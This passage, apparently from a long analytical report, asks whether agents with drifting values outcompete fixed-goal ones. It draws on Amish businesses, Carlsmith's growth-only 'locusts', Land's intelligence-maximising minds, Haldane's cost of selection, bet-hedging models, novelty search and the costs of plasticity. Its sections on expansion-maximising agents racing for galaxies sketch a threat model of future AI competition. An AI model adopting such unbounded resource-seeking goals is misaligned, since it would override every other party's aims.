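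The Amish ban their firms from trading on Sundays, suing anyone, advertising on television or having anything to do with alcohol or gambling. Owners may not own a car or a computer, or take electricity from the public grid. So Amish mechanics replace the electric motors in factory-made saws and drill presses with hydraulic or air-driven ones powered by a diesel engine. Owners hire outsiders to drive them and to run their payrolls and websites. Kraybill and colleagues say these workarounds make the firms less efficient. The limit on size may hold firms back more. Conservative groups frown on a firm with more than five or six employees, and even the most open groups think about thirty is enough. An owner who refuses to shrink or sell the firm may face excommunication.

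Still, *k* seems to be small. Fewer than 10 per cent of Amish businesses fail in their first five years, against about half of small businesses in the United States. The Amish figure is rough, based on one settlement and interviews with accountants, lawyers and business leaders. The church's practice of appointing three trustees to take over a struggling firm also lowers the failure rate, but that practice is part of why *k* seems small. The religion that imposes the bans also provides cheap loans, mutual insurance and workers whom the owner can trust, and these make up for much of the disadvantage the bans create.

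The workarounds also depend on neighbours who don't share the bans. Someone who isn't Amish has to drive the van, and about a third of Amish firms sell only to people who aren't Amish. The same rules would be far more limiting if everybody kept them.

It is less clear that the final goals have stayed the same. Kraybill and colleagues describe business owners who admire individual achievement, take holidays and own much nicer houses than their employees. Running a firm teaches people to plan and calculate, which the researchers think undercuts older values such as patience and submission. One or two generations may be too short a time to tell whether the new means are changing the final goals.

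Survivorship bias is a problem here too. The researchers interviewed 161 people who owned businesses at the time, so they heard little from those who had failed or left the church. The Amish have also died out in Europe, where they began, and we can't learn what the European branch lacked by studying only the American one. The Amish population doubles about every 18 years because families are large and at least 85 per cent of the children stay, so its growth doesn't show that Amish workshops do better than other people's.

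### Rivals that want growth itself

The agents discussed so far all want something besides growth, so they might some day have a reason to give up growth for it. A rival that wanted only growth would never have such a reason. Carlsmith calls such agents "locusts". They want to expand and consume resources as fast as possible, and have no further use for what they take. In his example, locusts arrive in a new galaxy and burn all of it to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Even an agent that wanted only paperclips would not do this, because it would want to use the galaxy to make paperclips.

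Locusts also can't be persuaded to race more slowly, because they like the waste that racing causes. A paperclip-maker and a humanitarian racing each other for galaxies would both prefer a slower race that wasted less, so they have something to negotiate about.

The locusts' extra speed matters more when both groups start from the same place. If they start at opposite ends of a row of 1,000 galaxies, the humanitarians still reach about 497 of them first, but they reach none first if both groups start at the same end.

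In *On Evolved Values*, Robin Hanson (2021) similarly predicted that with enough further evolution our descendants, biological or artificial, would simply know that they want more descendants. He has since revised his view. Selection favours creatures that do whatever gives them more descendants in the long run, and so far it has produced this behaviour in humans through a jumble of habits and desires that we barely understand. Hanson thought a plain, abstract goal would help our descendants work out what to do in surroundings their ancestors had never met.

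He thought this would hold in almost any environment that allows enough selection. If mobs punish deviants, selection will favour people who please mobs. If a world government decides who may have children, selection will favour people who gain influence over the government. Pleasing mobs and influencing the government are both only strategies for having more descendants.

The philosopher Nick Land proposes a different winning goal, intelligence. He argues against the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom states as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Land starts from the instrumental aims that Omohundro expects almost any advanced agent to have, such as self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources. Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes Land as saying that these aims "exhaust the domain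 of real purposes". Land argues that nature has never produced a final goal except by exaggerating an instrumental one.

Pollack grants that this may be true as history. But he replies that even if all our goals began as aids to reproduction, it doesn't follow that we should now adopt the aims that selection favours. He would feel free to choose whatever goals he liked, including loving his neighbour. That seems a good answer to the claim about what purposes are real, but it doesn't address the claim about who wins.

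*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a recent essay defending Land, accepts that a brilliant paperclip-maker could exist but argues that it would lose to competitors. The paperclip-maker would have to preserve its concept of a paperclip while its understanding of physics changed radically, and keep translating between the two. A mind that valued intelligence for its own sake would supposedly avoid this extra work, and would also be improving the one tool that helps in every environment.

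Translating a goal into the terms of a new theory does take resources, but these are a kind of overhead and belong in *c*. If translation is needed mainly after great upheavals in physics, and upheavals become rarer, the total may well be finite. The mind Land favours, one that values intelligence, has the same overhead, because it must decide what counts as intelligence each time its theory of minds changes. Even Hanson's descendants would have to decide whether a partial copy of a digital mind counts as a descendant.

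Another, simpler objection to Land is that an agent that wants intelligence for its own sake will acquire more of it than it needs to win. In a comment on the essay, one reader points out that ants thrive by being well tuned to their surroundings, and that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might beat a few very clever ones. The essay's author answers that ants aren't competing with us for the universe. That is true, but where intelligence takes a lot of resources and the surroundings are stable, a mind that keeps spending them on more intelligence has a *k* of its own.

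### Whether these rivals favour drift

Locusts, Hanson's descendants and Land's self-improving minds all have fixed goals. If a swarm of locusts came to value museums, it would slow down and other locusts would overtake it. Hanson's descendants are a particularly good example of instrumental flexibility because they court mobs, parliaments or dictators as needed without ever changing what they want.

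A lineage might well arrive at such a goal by drifting. Carlsmith suggests that agents may gain an advantage as they begin to value useful things for their own sake, and that selection therefore pushes them towards being locusts. But the advantage comes from the goal they arrive at. Once they have that goal, they have nothing to gain from drifting further and much to lose. This is bad for people who want something else, but it would be just as bad if nobody's values ever changed and one lineage had started out as locusts.

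Most of the other ways Carlsmith thinks strategy-stealing could fail also depend on what an agent's goals are. An agent may refuse to lie or steal. The fittest strategy may involve suffering or tyranny, which the agent considers bad in themselves. The agent may have something fragile to protect, such as human bodies. All of these raise *k*. It may also be easier to persuade people of some values than others. Carlsmith adds that agents who are less reflective or cautious may gain an advantage even if they make mistakes by their own standards.

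Only one item on his list is about drift as such. An agent that doesn't care what its successors value can save the resources that others use to control them. Land's thought experiment supports this. Gandhi is offered a pill that will make him far more intelligent but may change his values in ways he can't foresee. If he refuses, he may lose to someone who takes it. Critics have replied that he has other options, such as looking for a safer way to become more intelligent, but that search would take time that the person who took the pill doesn't need. So an agent can save something by not guarding its goals, and what it saves is the fixed-goal agent's *c*.

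An agent that wants growth for its own sake has a different advantage: it never has to divert resources to another goal. If a humanitarian lineage uses 1 per cent of its resources for other people's happiness in each generation, the loss compounds just as an overhead of 1 per cent would. Hanson warns altruists that someone who builds a useful bridge with resources that could have gone to their own descendants will leave fewer bridge-builders in the world.

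Christiano answered that the humanitarians should save everything and spend it once the competition is over. But if the competition never ends, they must either lose ground by spending or save forever without creating the happiness they value.

### Defence and limits on competition

The harm locusts would do depends heavily on whether a small force can hold territory against a larger one. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that defenders will have the advantage in space, and their confidence surprises him. A commenter on his talk put the chance of a defensive advantage at about 80 per cent, and estimated that doing nothing about locusts would therefore lose about 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation. Nobody has much evidence for the 80 per cent figure, but if it is roughly right, most stable goals could survive in most futures even if locusts exist.

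Carlsmith also concedes that his argument is "a little cheat-sy", because he can pick the rival from among all possible value systems, and so can always find one that lacks whatever scruple or weakness he is worried about. The value systems that actually compete are a much smaller set, which may never include a locust. Many actual rivals will have scruples of their own, or fragile dependants to protect. He also doesn't think competitiveness is a single scale with one winner at the top, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land.

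The remaining answer is to limit competition by forbidding anyone to create locusts, or by restricting reproduction, the settlement of space or the build-up of weapons. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably need a good deal of this, at least against locust-like values, but he finds it frightening because the power to stop locusts could also be used to impose tyranny or stagnation. Hanson thought the only way out was for a strong government of the whole civilisation to stop evolution or slow it drastically. He thought such a civilisation would slowly rot and that this solution was not worth it. He later added that there might be equilibria in which maximising reproduction also serves some other set of values, though these equilibria might be hard to maintain.

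A ban on locusts alone would restrict everyone much less than ending evolution would, and everyone who wants to use the galaxies for something would have a reason to support it. But a member of Carlsmith's audience pointed out that the first locusts will only be half-locusts. They will presumably want a few other things too, and will look a lot like ambitious people.

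## Is drift a good way to adapt?

Imagine a hundred families making harness in 1910, each with heirs whose final goals drift at random. Twenty years later, one family's heirs love upholstery, a few families still care about horses, and the rest care most about chess, prayer or local politics. When tractors replace horses, the upholsterers start making car seats and most of the others go out of business. A visitor in 1950 would find that the people in the trade love making seats, and might conclude that the trade had adapted by changing its values.

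In a sense drift had worked, but only in combination with bankruptcy. Drift produced a hundred variants unrelated to what was coming, and bankruptcy removed nearly all of them. Without the bankruptcies, the heirs' goals would just have scattered further. The trade adapted, but ninety-nine of the hundred families did not, so a family that relied on drift had only a one-in-a-hundred chance of adapting. Even the family that succeeded wasn't safe, because its grandchildren's goals would drift again.

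Drift makes more sense for a lineage with many branches, since one lucky branch can grow to replace the others. Such a lineage can adapt without anyone in it understanding what has changed, but it loses the branches whose values drifted in unhelpful directions.

### The cost of natural selection

In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane tried to calculate how many deaths adaptation by natural selection requires, in a paper reprinted in *Selected Genetic Papers of J.B.S. Haldane* (1990). His example was the peppered moth. Light-coloured moths were hard to see on lichen-covered tree trunks until smoke killed the lichens and blackened the trunks in industrial parts of England. Birds then ate the light moths, and a dark type that had been rare replaced them. Selection this strong can halve the share of the more conspicuous type in a single day. The species survived, but if ten other independent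 traits had come under equally strong selection at once, only one in 1,024 of the original type would have lived. Haldane presumed that the species would have died out.

He went on to count selective deaths, meaning deaths that would not have happened if the dead had carried the better variant. If the variant starts as a share *p*₀ of an asexually reproducing population and ends up replacing everything else, the selective deaths add up to about ln(1/*p*₀) times the population. For a variant that starts in one organism in 10,000, that is 9.2 times the population. The total depends mainly on how rare the variant was when the population came to need it. The strength of selection makes little difference unless it is extreme, because weaker selection kills fewer in each generation but takes more generations.

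In sexual species the total number of deaths is usually higher, and Haldane took 30 times the population as typical. He guessed that a species can usually spare about a tenth of its reproductive capacity for such deaths, which allows one gene to replace another every 300 generations. At that rate, two species that differ in 1,000 genes need at least 300,000 generations to diverge.

Later biologists have undermined Haldane's figure of 300 generations per replacement more than his idea that selection has a cost. Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025) trace the dispute in *Substitution load revisited*. Haldane compared the average organism with an ideal one that carried every useful variant, which probably doesn't exist. Warren Ewens instead used the best organism likely to appear in a population of a million, which reduced the minimum gap between replacements to about 20 generations. Masatoshi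 Nei and Joseph Felsenstein based the limit on how many surplus offspring a population can lose. If each adult leaves *k* offspring for selection to act on, and a variant starts at frequency *p*₀, replacements must be at least ln(1/*p*₀)/ln *k* generations apart. That gap is 97 generations with Haldane's 10 per cent (*k* = 1.1) and just over 13 when *k* is 2.

The 10 per cent ceiling was a guess. Matheson and colleagues checked it against survival records for 517 genetic lines of thale cress, a small weed, under eight sets of experimental conditions. Between 8.5 and 95 per cent of the deaths were selective. Plants in the wild probably die more often for reasons unconnected with their genes, so the selective share may be lower there, but a general ceiling of 10 per cent is still hard to defend.

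Other critics think Haldane overstated the cost itself. Kimura and Crow, in *Natural selection and gene substitution*, report the mathematician William Feller's argument that the cost may be much lower, because Haldane ignored changes in population size. John Maynard Smith argued that one death can count towards many replacements at once. According to *Sex solves Haldane's dilemma* (2019), the costs of selecting many genes add up only in asexual populations.

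That last result may matter for values. An organisation that copies its whole outlook from one founder resembles an asexual organism, and each useful change has to spread through it separately. People who pick up ideals from parents, friends and books can combine useful changes that arose in different places, so they should need fewer "deaths" to adapt through drift. In either case, the "deaths" can be losses of customers, members or wealth.

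A planner can often avoid these losses by rejecting a bad idea before trying it. The harness makers could work out that they wouldn't earn a living from chess without anyone going bankrupt in the attempt. But a planner has to notice that something has changed, and watching for changes takes resources too.

### Noticing a change or guessing

In 2005 Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler compared these two ways of coping with a changing environment. They modelled populations of genetically identical organisms that can each take several forms. In one population, every organism carries a sensor that slows growth a little in every generation but lets the organism switch to the right form soon after the environment changes. In the other, the organisms have no sensor, but a few offspring switch form at random, so some are already in the right form when the environment changes.

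A simplified version has two environments and two forms. Organisms whose form matches the environment double in number each generation, and mismatched ones halve. The environment flips every *N* generations. Each offspring has a probability *m* of differing in form from its parent. A population that always matched its environment would grow by ln 2, or about 0.69, per generation on a logarithmic scale. One that never switched would double each generation for *N* generations, then halve each generation for the next *N*, returning to its original size.

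Random switching has two costs. While the environment is stable, a share *m* of the offspring in each generation take the wrong form, which lowers growth by about *m*. When the environment flips, only a fraction of about *m* of the population has the right form, and the population has to regrow from that fraction. This loses about ln(1/*m*) at each flip, or ln(1/*m*)/*N* per generation. The total is roughly

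*m* + ln(1/*m*)/*N*.

Raising *m* increases the first cost and reduces the second. The total is least when 1 − 1/(*mN*) = 0, so the best rate is *m* = 1/*N*, and the cost is then

(1 + ln *N*)/*N*.

For *N* = 20 this is about 0.20 per generation, more than a quarter of the greatest possible growth. For *N* = 1,000 it is about 0.008. A fuller calculation lowers both figures by about 0.5/*N*. The term ln(1/*m*) corresponds to Haldane's ln(1/*p*₀), since both depend on how rare the right variant is when the change comes.

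A flexible population that noticed every flip at once would lose only its overhead *c*, so it does better than a population that switches at random when *c* is below (1 + ln *N*)/*N*. With an overhead of 0.02, it does better if the environment flips more often than about every 340 generations. With an overhead of 0.001, that threshold rises to a little over 10,000 generations. Blind variation therefore does best when change is rare, although people usually recommend experiments for turbulent times. This is because the sensor's overhead is the same in quiet generations as in busy ones, while a population that switches at random can lower its switching rate almost to zero.

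Kussell and Leibler thought this might explain why some bacteria survive antibiotics. In *E. coli*, a few cells spontaneously enter a slow-growing state in which antibiotics are much less likely to kill them. Experiments had not shown that the cells sense the drug first, but had not ruled it out. Antibiotics may be rare where these bacteria naturally live, which would favour random switching, but there is little direct evidence of how rare they are.

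An agent that plans can reduce its overhead by holding reviews less often, which narrows the gap with random switching but doesn't close it. Suppose each full review causes a loss of 0.02 and the agent holds one every five generations. It then loses 0.004 per generation to reviews and notices each flip in the environment about two and a half generations late on average. If the environment flips every 1,000 generations, the total loss is about 0.0075 per generation, almost the same as for random switching. If it flips every 10,000 generations, even the best review schedule loses about 0.0024, compared with 0.0010 for random switching.

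Uncertainty about the next environment, by contrast, makes random switching less effective. If any of ten new environments might follow the present one, random switchers have to spread themselves over ten forms, and the right one is only a tenth as common when its environment arrives. This adds ln 10, or 2.3, to the loss from each change. For *N* = 20, the loss rises from 0.20 to about 0.31 per generation. Kussell and Leibler found the same effect in their general model, where the extra loss equals the entropy of the environment, a measure of how unpredictable its changes are. Random switching doesn't help at all if it can't produce the right form, just as switching between harness, saddles and boots in 1890 wouldn't have produced a car seat.

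### Hedging with fixed goals

The organisms in this model are poor examples of value drift. They all have the same genes, including those that set the switching rate, and pass them on unchanged. Only their form varies, and form is closer to a strategy than to a goal. A fixed-goal family can do the same by keeping nine branches in the car seat business and one in saddlery, and agreeing to support whichever branches fail.

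The share to hold back can be very small. According to *Integrative biology of persister cell formation*, a review of research on these slow-growing cells, the best share of them equals the chance of a condition that threatens extinction. The reason is simple if we suppose that the protected share *f* adds nothing in good times, while everything else dies in a catastrophe that has probability *p*. The part of long-run growth that depends on *f* is then

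(1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*) + *p* ln *f*,

which is greatest when *f* = *p*. If catastrophe comes once in 1,000 generations, the lineage should hold back a thousandth of its resources. This is the rule *m* = 1/*N* again.

A lineage can also combine hedging with monitoring its environment. *Evolution of Stress Response in the Face of Unreliable Environmental Signals* models organisms that get a warning before some dangers but not others. Random switching is their only protection against dangers that come without warning, and the best switching rate rises as such dangers become more common. *Single-Cell Dynamics Reveals Sustained Growth during Diauxic Shifts* found that in *E. coli* grown on glucose, only some cells happen to make enough of the machinery for detecting lactose. Those cells respond at once when lactose appears and the others respond slowly, so part of the population can respond quickly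 without every cell having to make that much machinery in advance.

People can tell each other what they see, whereas in Kussell and Leibler's model every organism maintains its own sensor. If ten branches of a family rely on one cousin who reads the trade papers, an overhead of 0.02 falls to 0.002 for each branch, and the point at which random switching outperforms sensing moves from about 340 generations to about 4,700. This seems to me the strongest reason to doubt that the bacterial result applies to families, firms or states.

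Whether an agent hedges depends on what it wants. Suppose a lineage doubles every generation, with a one-in-1,000 chance each time of a catastrophe that kills everyone unprotected. Leaving every member unprotected gives the highest expected number of descendants, because the lineage becomes enormous in the rare histories where it survives. But an unprotected lineage has only about a one-in-22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 generations. An agent that wanted the highest expected number of descendants would take that gamble, and its lineage would almost certainly die out, while an agent that wanted its lineage to continue would hedge.

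### Searching without an objective

Hedging works only if somebody can list the alternatives. Drift might still find things that nobody pursuing a goal would have looked for. Haldane noted that some improvements need several genes to change together, and that random drift in small, isolated groups might occasionally produce the combination. More broadly, *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) attributes adaptation to two processes, one that improves fitness and one that explores without any objective, and argues that drift and relaxed selection appear necessary to explain why life has become more complex.

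In the best-known experiments on this question, Lehman and Stanley (2011, *Abandoning Objectives*) evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The mazes were deceptive: some dead ends lay close to the exit, so a robot could get nearer to the exit by going the wrong way. Objective search bred from the robots that finished nearest the exit. Novelty search ignored the exit and bred from robots that finished far from where others had, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier robots whose behaviour had been unusual. A control bred from robots chosen at random. Each run tested up to 250,000 robots.

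| Maze | Runs solved by objective search | Runs solved by novelty search | Runs solved by random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tried |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 tests on average and objective search about 56,000. Novelty search also did better at training a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Its robots covered 4.0 metres in fifteen seconds on average, against 2.9 for objective search, and the best one covered 13.7 metres, against 6.8 for objective search's best.

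These results count against an agent that insists on getting visibly closer to its goal at every step, but they also give little support to drift. Random selection, the closest thing to drift in the experiment, did worse than both novelty search and objective search in the medium maze, and about as badly as objective search in the hard one. Novelty search succeeded because it selected strongly for novelty and kept a record of where it had been.

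Lehman and Stanley conclude, "To achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them." They abandoned a measure of distance to the exit, but they still wanted a robot that reached it. They tested every robot to see whether it had, because novelty search would otherwise have continued past the solution. In this report's terms, reaching the exit was the final goal, and getting closer to it was a heuristic that worked badly in that maze.

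### When novelty fails

The third row of the table shows one limit. With two walls gone, robots could wander into the empty space outside and easily finish somewhere new without learning anything about mazes. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) also reports that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains. Novelty search comes to resemble a uniform random search of all possible behaviours over a long enough run, according to *Particle Swarm Optimization based on Novelty Search* (2022). Such a search is hopeless when there are endless possible behaviours, though it is tolerable in a small maze.

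Novelty search does not fail just because a maze is more elaborate. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) compared it with surprise search, a related method that rewards behaviour for differing from what recent trends predict. In a very hard maze, surprise search took about 76,000 tests on average and novelty search took about 116,000. In an extremely hard maze, they took about 155,000 and 178,000. Both methods were far more efficient than objective search in deceptive mazes.

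The result also depends on what counts as new. When Lehman and Stanley rewarded robots for finishing at a new distance from the exit, instead of in a new place, successful runs in the hard maze fell from 39 to 11. Two robots at opposite ends of the maze could be equally far from the exit, so the search treated them as the same and threw away useful starting points. Whoever chooses the measure needs some idea of which differences matter, and Lehman and Stanley had one because they knew they were looking for a place.

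Novelty search is also poor at refining solutions, because it rewards an improvement only if it looks new. *Novelty search employed into the development of cancer treatment simulations* (2020) found that mixing novelty into the objective gave better solutions in the first steps, but an ordinary genetic algorithm did better within ten steps. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026), which studied search guided by language models, found almost no relation between how novel a run's proposals were and how well the run did. Runs that made frequent small improvements did best. This suggests that many practical problems are less deceptive than the hard maze, although all the runs were trying to improve a score, so the study did not test pure novelty search.

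There are several ways to combine searching for novelty with pursuing an objective. *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Selection* (2018) describes methods that add novelty to the objective, use novelty to build a varied pool and then search that pool by objective, or search for novelty and then use the objective to choose among the results. Lehman and Stanley suggest another method, rewarding novelty only among candidates that meet a minimum standard. Similarly, a family could let its younger members try any trade they liked as long as they earned enough to eat.

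### Whether a fixed-goal agent would search enough

An agent with fixed goals can use all of these methods. It can randomise its strategies, pay some of its members to try odd things, or ignore its goal for a while if it expects to reach it sooner that way. *EvoX* (2026) describes a system that does part of this automatically. It uses a language model to improve solutions to a problem, and when progress stalls, the model writes a new search strategy based on how earlier ones performed. The objective stays the same throughout.

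*Habitats* (2026) evolves objectives through selection rather than drift. One language model picks which objectives to keep and suggests how to vary them, and another turns the suggestions into working code. The resulting behaviours helped agents learn new tasks quickly, including tasks that had played no part in the evolution. These results don't show that drift helps agents adapt, because the system selects objectives for survival and diversity, among other things. Its designers also used the objectives to serve a constant purpose, which was to find useful and varied behaviour.

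It is harder to say whether an agent has to foresee that such a search will help. It doesn't need to know what the search will find. Lehman and Stanley could not have said which dead end would be a useful starting point. Nor does it always need to know in advance that its surroundings are deceptive, since it can wait, as EvoX does, until progress stalls. But progress doesn't always stall in time to warn the agent. A harness maker in 1905 could still have a full order book, though cars would later remove most of the demand for harnesses.

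An agent that can't rely on a warning must always set aside some resources for experiments, and has to decide how much. Spending 1 per cent of its resources in each generation for 100 generations would leave it with 37 per cent of what it would otherwise have had. To break even, the experiments would have to multiply its resources by 2.7 in that time. The switching model gives an idea of how much a lineage loses by misjudging how often changes come. A lineage that sets *m* for a change every 1,000 generations, when changes actually come every 20, loses about 0.35 per generation instead of 0.20. One that makes the opposite mistake loses 0.053 instead of 0.008.

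Drift has the same problem. Only selection among lineages makes heirs' values drift at the right speed, by removing lineages whose values drift too fast or too slowly. Selection could shape a fixed-goal lineage's habits of experimenting in the same way. Bacteria have no foresight, but Kussell and Leibler expect natural selection to bring their switching rates close to optimal, given enough time. Similarly, a family could inherit a rule that one child in ten must leave the business, without anyone remembering why.

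People who reason about a rule can talk themselves out of it. After three uneventful generations, a careful manager may point out that the tenth child has never brought back anything useful, and end the practice shortly before the family needs it. Heirs whose values drift will keep trying odd things whether or not anyone approves. This is an advantage of drift, but probably a limited one. It matters only where experiments help too rarely for the agent to see the benefit and its general understanding is too poor to make up for that. A family that knows it may be tempted to drop the rule can also make the rule hard to repeal.

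In principle, a fixed-goal agent can stop searching more easily because it can check the results against its goal. It can keep what serves that goal, drop the rest, and put less effort into searching once it stops helping. A drifting lineage keeps drifting even after it has found a good set of values. How well the check works depends on how quickly results come in. Lehman and Stanley could tell at the end of each trial whether a robot had finished within five units of the exit. A family that sends a daughter to try a new trade may wait thirty years to learn whether it was a good idea, and by then she may not want to give it up.

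## What does flexibility cost living things?

The overhead figures so far, such as 0.02 or 0.001 per generation, have been guesses. Overhead would be hard to measure in a family or a firm, but biologists have spent decades trying to measure something similar in plants and animals.

Many organisms can change their form or behaviour in response to their conditions without any change in their genes, an ability biologists call phenotypic plasticity. Some water fleas, for example, grow a longer spine on the head when they detect chemicals that predators give off.

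*Constraints on the evolution of phenotypic plasticity* (Murren, Auld and colleagues, 2015) uses the water flea to separate what an animal loses by having a trait from what it loses by being able to change it. Suppose some fleas always grow a short spine, some always grow a long one, and some grow a long one only when they detect predators. In water without predators, the fleas that always grow a long spine do worse than the short-spined ones because they have grown a spine they don't need. In water with predators, the switchers have the same long spines as the fleas that always grow them, so if the switchers still leave fewer offspring, the difference is what they lose by being able to switch. Only this loss from being able to switch resembles overhead, like the machines that every firm making car seats has to buy, whatever its owners ultimately want.

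The analogy is only partial, because genes are not goals. A water flea grows a spine because its ancestors left more offspring when they responded to the same chemicals in the same way, not because it wants to survive and has worked out that a spine would help. It will keep responding that way even if the chemicals come to signal something else. Learning is a closer match. Kawecki, in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, points out that captive birds quickly learn to press levers for food, although their ancestors never encountered levers. The birds still want food and have found a new way to get it. But learning needs a brain, so we should also expect it to have the largest costs.

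### Costs and limits

In 1998 DeWitt, Sih and Wilson divided the obstacles to plasticity into costs and limits. A cost lowers a plastic organism's fitness compared with a fixed organism that has the same trait. A limit prevents the plastic organism from producing the best trait at all. De Lisle and Rowe (2023), in *Condition dependence and the paradox of missing plasticity costs*, list the five costs that DeWitt and colleagues identified:

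- An organism has to maintain the machinery for sensing and responding, even when it is idle. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight and uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest, though it does much besides learning.
- Producing a trait on demand may take more energy than producing the same trait in a fixed way, as if a flea that grew its spine late had to rebuild part of its head.
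- Gathering information takes time and carries risks. A young bee that must find out which flowers hold nectar will waste trips on empty ones.
- Development that responds to conditions may also respond to accidents, so that two switching fleas in the same pond grow different spines.
- Genes that make an organism more flexible may harm it in some unrelated way.

Difficulty recognising and carrying out a fitter strategy limits agents more than the overhead of being flexible does. One difficulty is unreliable information. Langerhans and DeWitt (2002) found that snails change their shells in response to sunfish in general, including sunfish that don't eat snails, so some take on the drawbacks of the defence without any benefit. Another difficulty is delay. *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development* explains that adjustments take time and resources, so an animal's options can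 narrow as it develops. Some birds avoid the delay by starting courtship when days lengthen, before conditions are right for breeding.

According to *Characterization, costs, cues and future perspectives of phenotypic plasticity*, flexible organisms may also have a narrower range, in that they may not be able to develop a form as far as organisms that always develop it. Similarly, a family that could go into any of ten trades might never become as good at upholstery as a family that had done nothing else for a century.

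### The missing cost

The costs of plasticity have been harder to find than researchers expected. Murren and colleagues counted 536 tests in Van Buskirk and Steiner's 2009 review of the evidence. Greater plasticity went with higher fitness in 262 tests, lower fitness in another 262, and no difference in 12. About 20 per cent of the tests were statistically significant in each direction. That is more than chance should produce, but Murren and colleagues suspect that small samples, unreported null results and repeated tests on related traits contributed to the excess.

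The soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* can form tough spores when food runs short. Maughan and colleagues kept five populations for 6,000 generations in conditions where they did not need spores, and all five lost the ability to form them. If keeping the ability had reduced the bacteria's fitness, selection should have removed it faster than random mutations alone would. The researchers detected no such disadvantage in four of the five populations, and the fifth may have lost the ability because the mutation responsible happened to occur alongside a useful one.

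Flexibility can take little effort to keep and still disappear when nobody uses it. A family that has made harness for two hundred years may have forgotten how to change trades, even though remembering would have been easy. Its accounts would show no overhead from staying flexible during the quiet years, and it would discover the loss only when tractors replaced horses. Regular practice might prevent this, but it would add to the overhead.

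If plasticity really reduces fitness so little, it is puzzling that organisms don't have more of it. De Lisle and Rowe cite a survey of plant transplant experiments in which about half of the traits showed no significant plasticity. They suggest that the reduction in fitness may be real but hidden by differences in condition, meaning the total resources an organism has available. Similarly, firms with a research department might grow fastest because only prosperous firms can afford one. A survey would then suggest that research departments cost firms nothing, or even helped them grow.

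In the simpler of their two models, plasticity rises in proportion to condition. Let β be the amount by which better condition raises fitness through everything except plasticity, and *C* the cost of the plasticity that comes with it. After allowing for the trait itself, researchers will measure an effect proportional to

β − *C*.

If β is 0.3 and *C* is 0.1, plasticity appears to raise fitness by 0.2. Researchers would see a cost only if *C* were larger than β, which De Lisle and Rowe consider unlikely. So a substantial cost could escape the usual tests, but their argument is no reason to think the cost is substantial in any particular species.

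Other explanations don't depend on a hidden cost at moderate plasticity. *The role of phenotypic plasticity in the establishment of range margins* speculates that the cost is slight until an organism becomes very plastic, then climbs steeply. Murren and colleagues emphasize weak selection more. Selection keeps improving a specialist's one form because it is always in use, but a generalist uses each of its forms only some of the time, so harmful mutations can build up in the forms it rarely needs.

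### Breeding flies to learn

Murren and colleagues make an exception for learning, which they think may have inherent disadvantages. The best-known evidence comes from fruit flies that Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred for the ability to learn. In each generation, they offered the flies two places to lay eggs, one flavoured with orange and the other with pineapple, and made one bitter with quinine, which flies can taste but not smell. Three hours later, they gave the flies the same choice without quinine, and bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. They alternated the bitter flavour between generations so that an inborn liking for orange or pineapple would not help for long.

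Within two dozen generations, flies from all the selected populations could learn to avoid the flavour that had been bitter, while flies from unselected control populations still showed no detectable learning in the same test. The selected flies also became better at learning to avoid a smell paired with violent shaking, so their improvement in learning was fairly general and not limited to fruit flavours.

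Mery and Kawecki then tested how well the larvae competed for food. They couldn't tell selected flies from controls by sight, so they put each kind in separate vials with a white-eyed strain and so little food that fewer than half of all the larvae survived. Control flies made up about 80 per cent of the survivors in their vials, but selected flies made up only about 55 per cent in theirs. Crosses between populations ruled out inbreeding as the explanation.

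In easier conditions, the selected flies did as well as the controls in survival to adulthood, speed of development, body size and early egg-laying. But they aged faster, with females living 15 per cent shorter lives than controls and males 10 per cent shorter. Kawecki doubts that this matters much in nature, where flies rarely live long enough to grow old.

The trade-off also worked in reverse. Flies that had evolved to grow on very poor food learned less well than their controls. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found in *Learning ability and longevity* that flies from long-lived populations had almost 40 per cent less learning ability early in life. These findings make it less likely that the first result was due to chance in which flies Mery and Kawecki bred from.

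These drawbacks may be specific to fruit flies. *What are the costs of learning?* describes a similar experiment with parasitoid wasps, which lay their eggs in other insects. Wasps bred for fast learning lived as long as control wasps, had similar fat reserves and laid as many eggs. The only sign of a drawback was that their learning ability gradually declined once selection for it stopped. However, the wasps lived in comfortable conditions, in which fruit flies also showed few drawbacks.

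Over a longer period, selection may also reduce the drawbacks of flexibility. An ancestor of brewer's yeast had one gene that both detected the sugar galactose and helped to digest it, so the yeast had to keep the gene partly active even when there was no galactose. The gene later duplicated. One copy now does the detecting at a low level of activity, and the yeast turns up the other only when there is galactose to digest. The fruit flies would have had little chance of a similar improvement in two dozen generations.

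### Inherited aims and learned habits

An animal that learns needs some way to tell whether things are going well. *Learning and evolution* points out that an animal's senses provide this information only very indirectly, since nothing it sees or smells shows how many offspring it will have. Evolution may solve the problem by giving animals an inherited way to judge what they sense, which guides their learning.

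Ackley and Littman simulated this arrangement in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1992). Their agents lived in a world with food and predators, and each inherited two small neural networks. One network rated the agent's situation and stayed the same throughout the agent's life. The other chose what to do, and learned to repeat actions that were followed by a better rating. Populations that combined evolution with learning survived better than populations with only one of the two.

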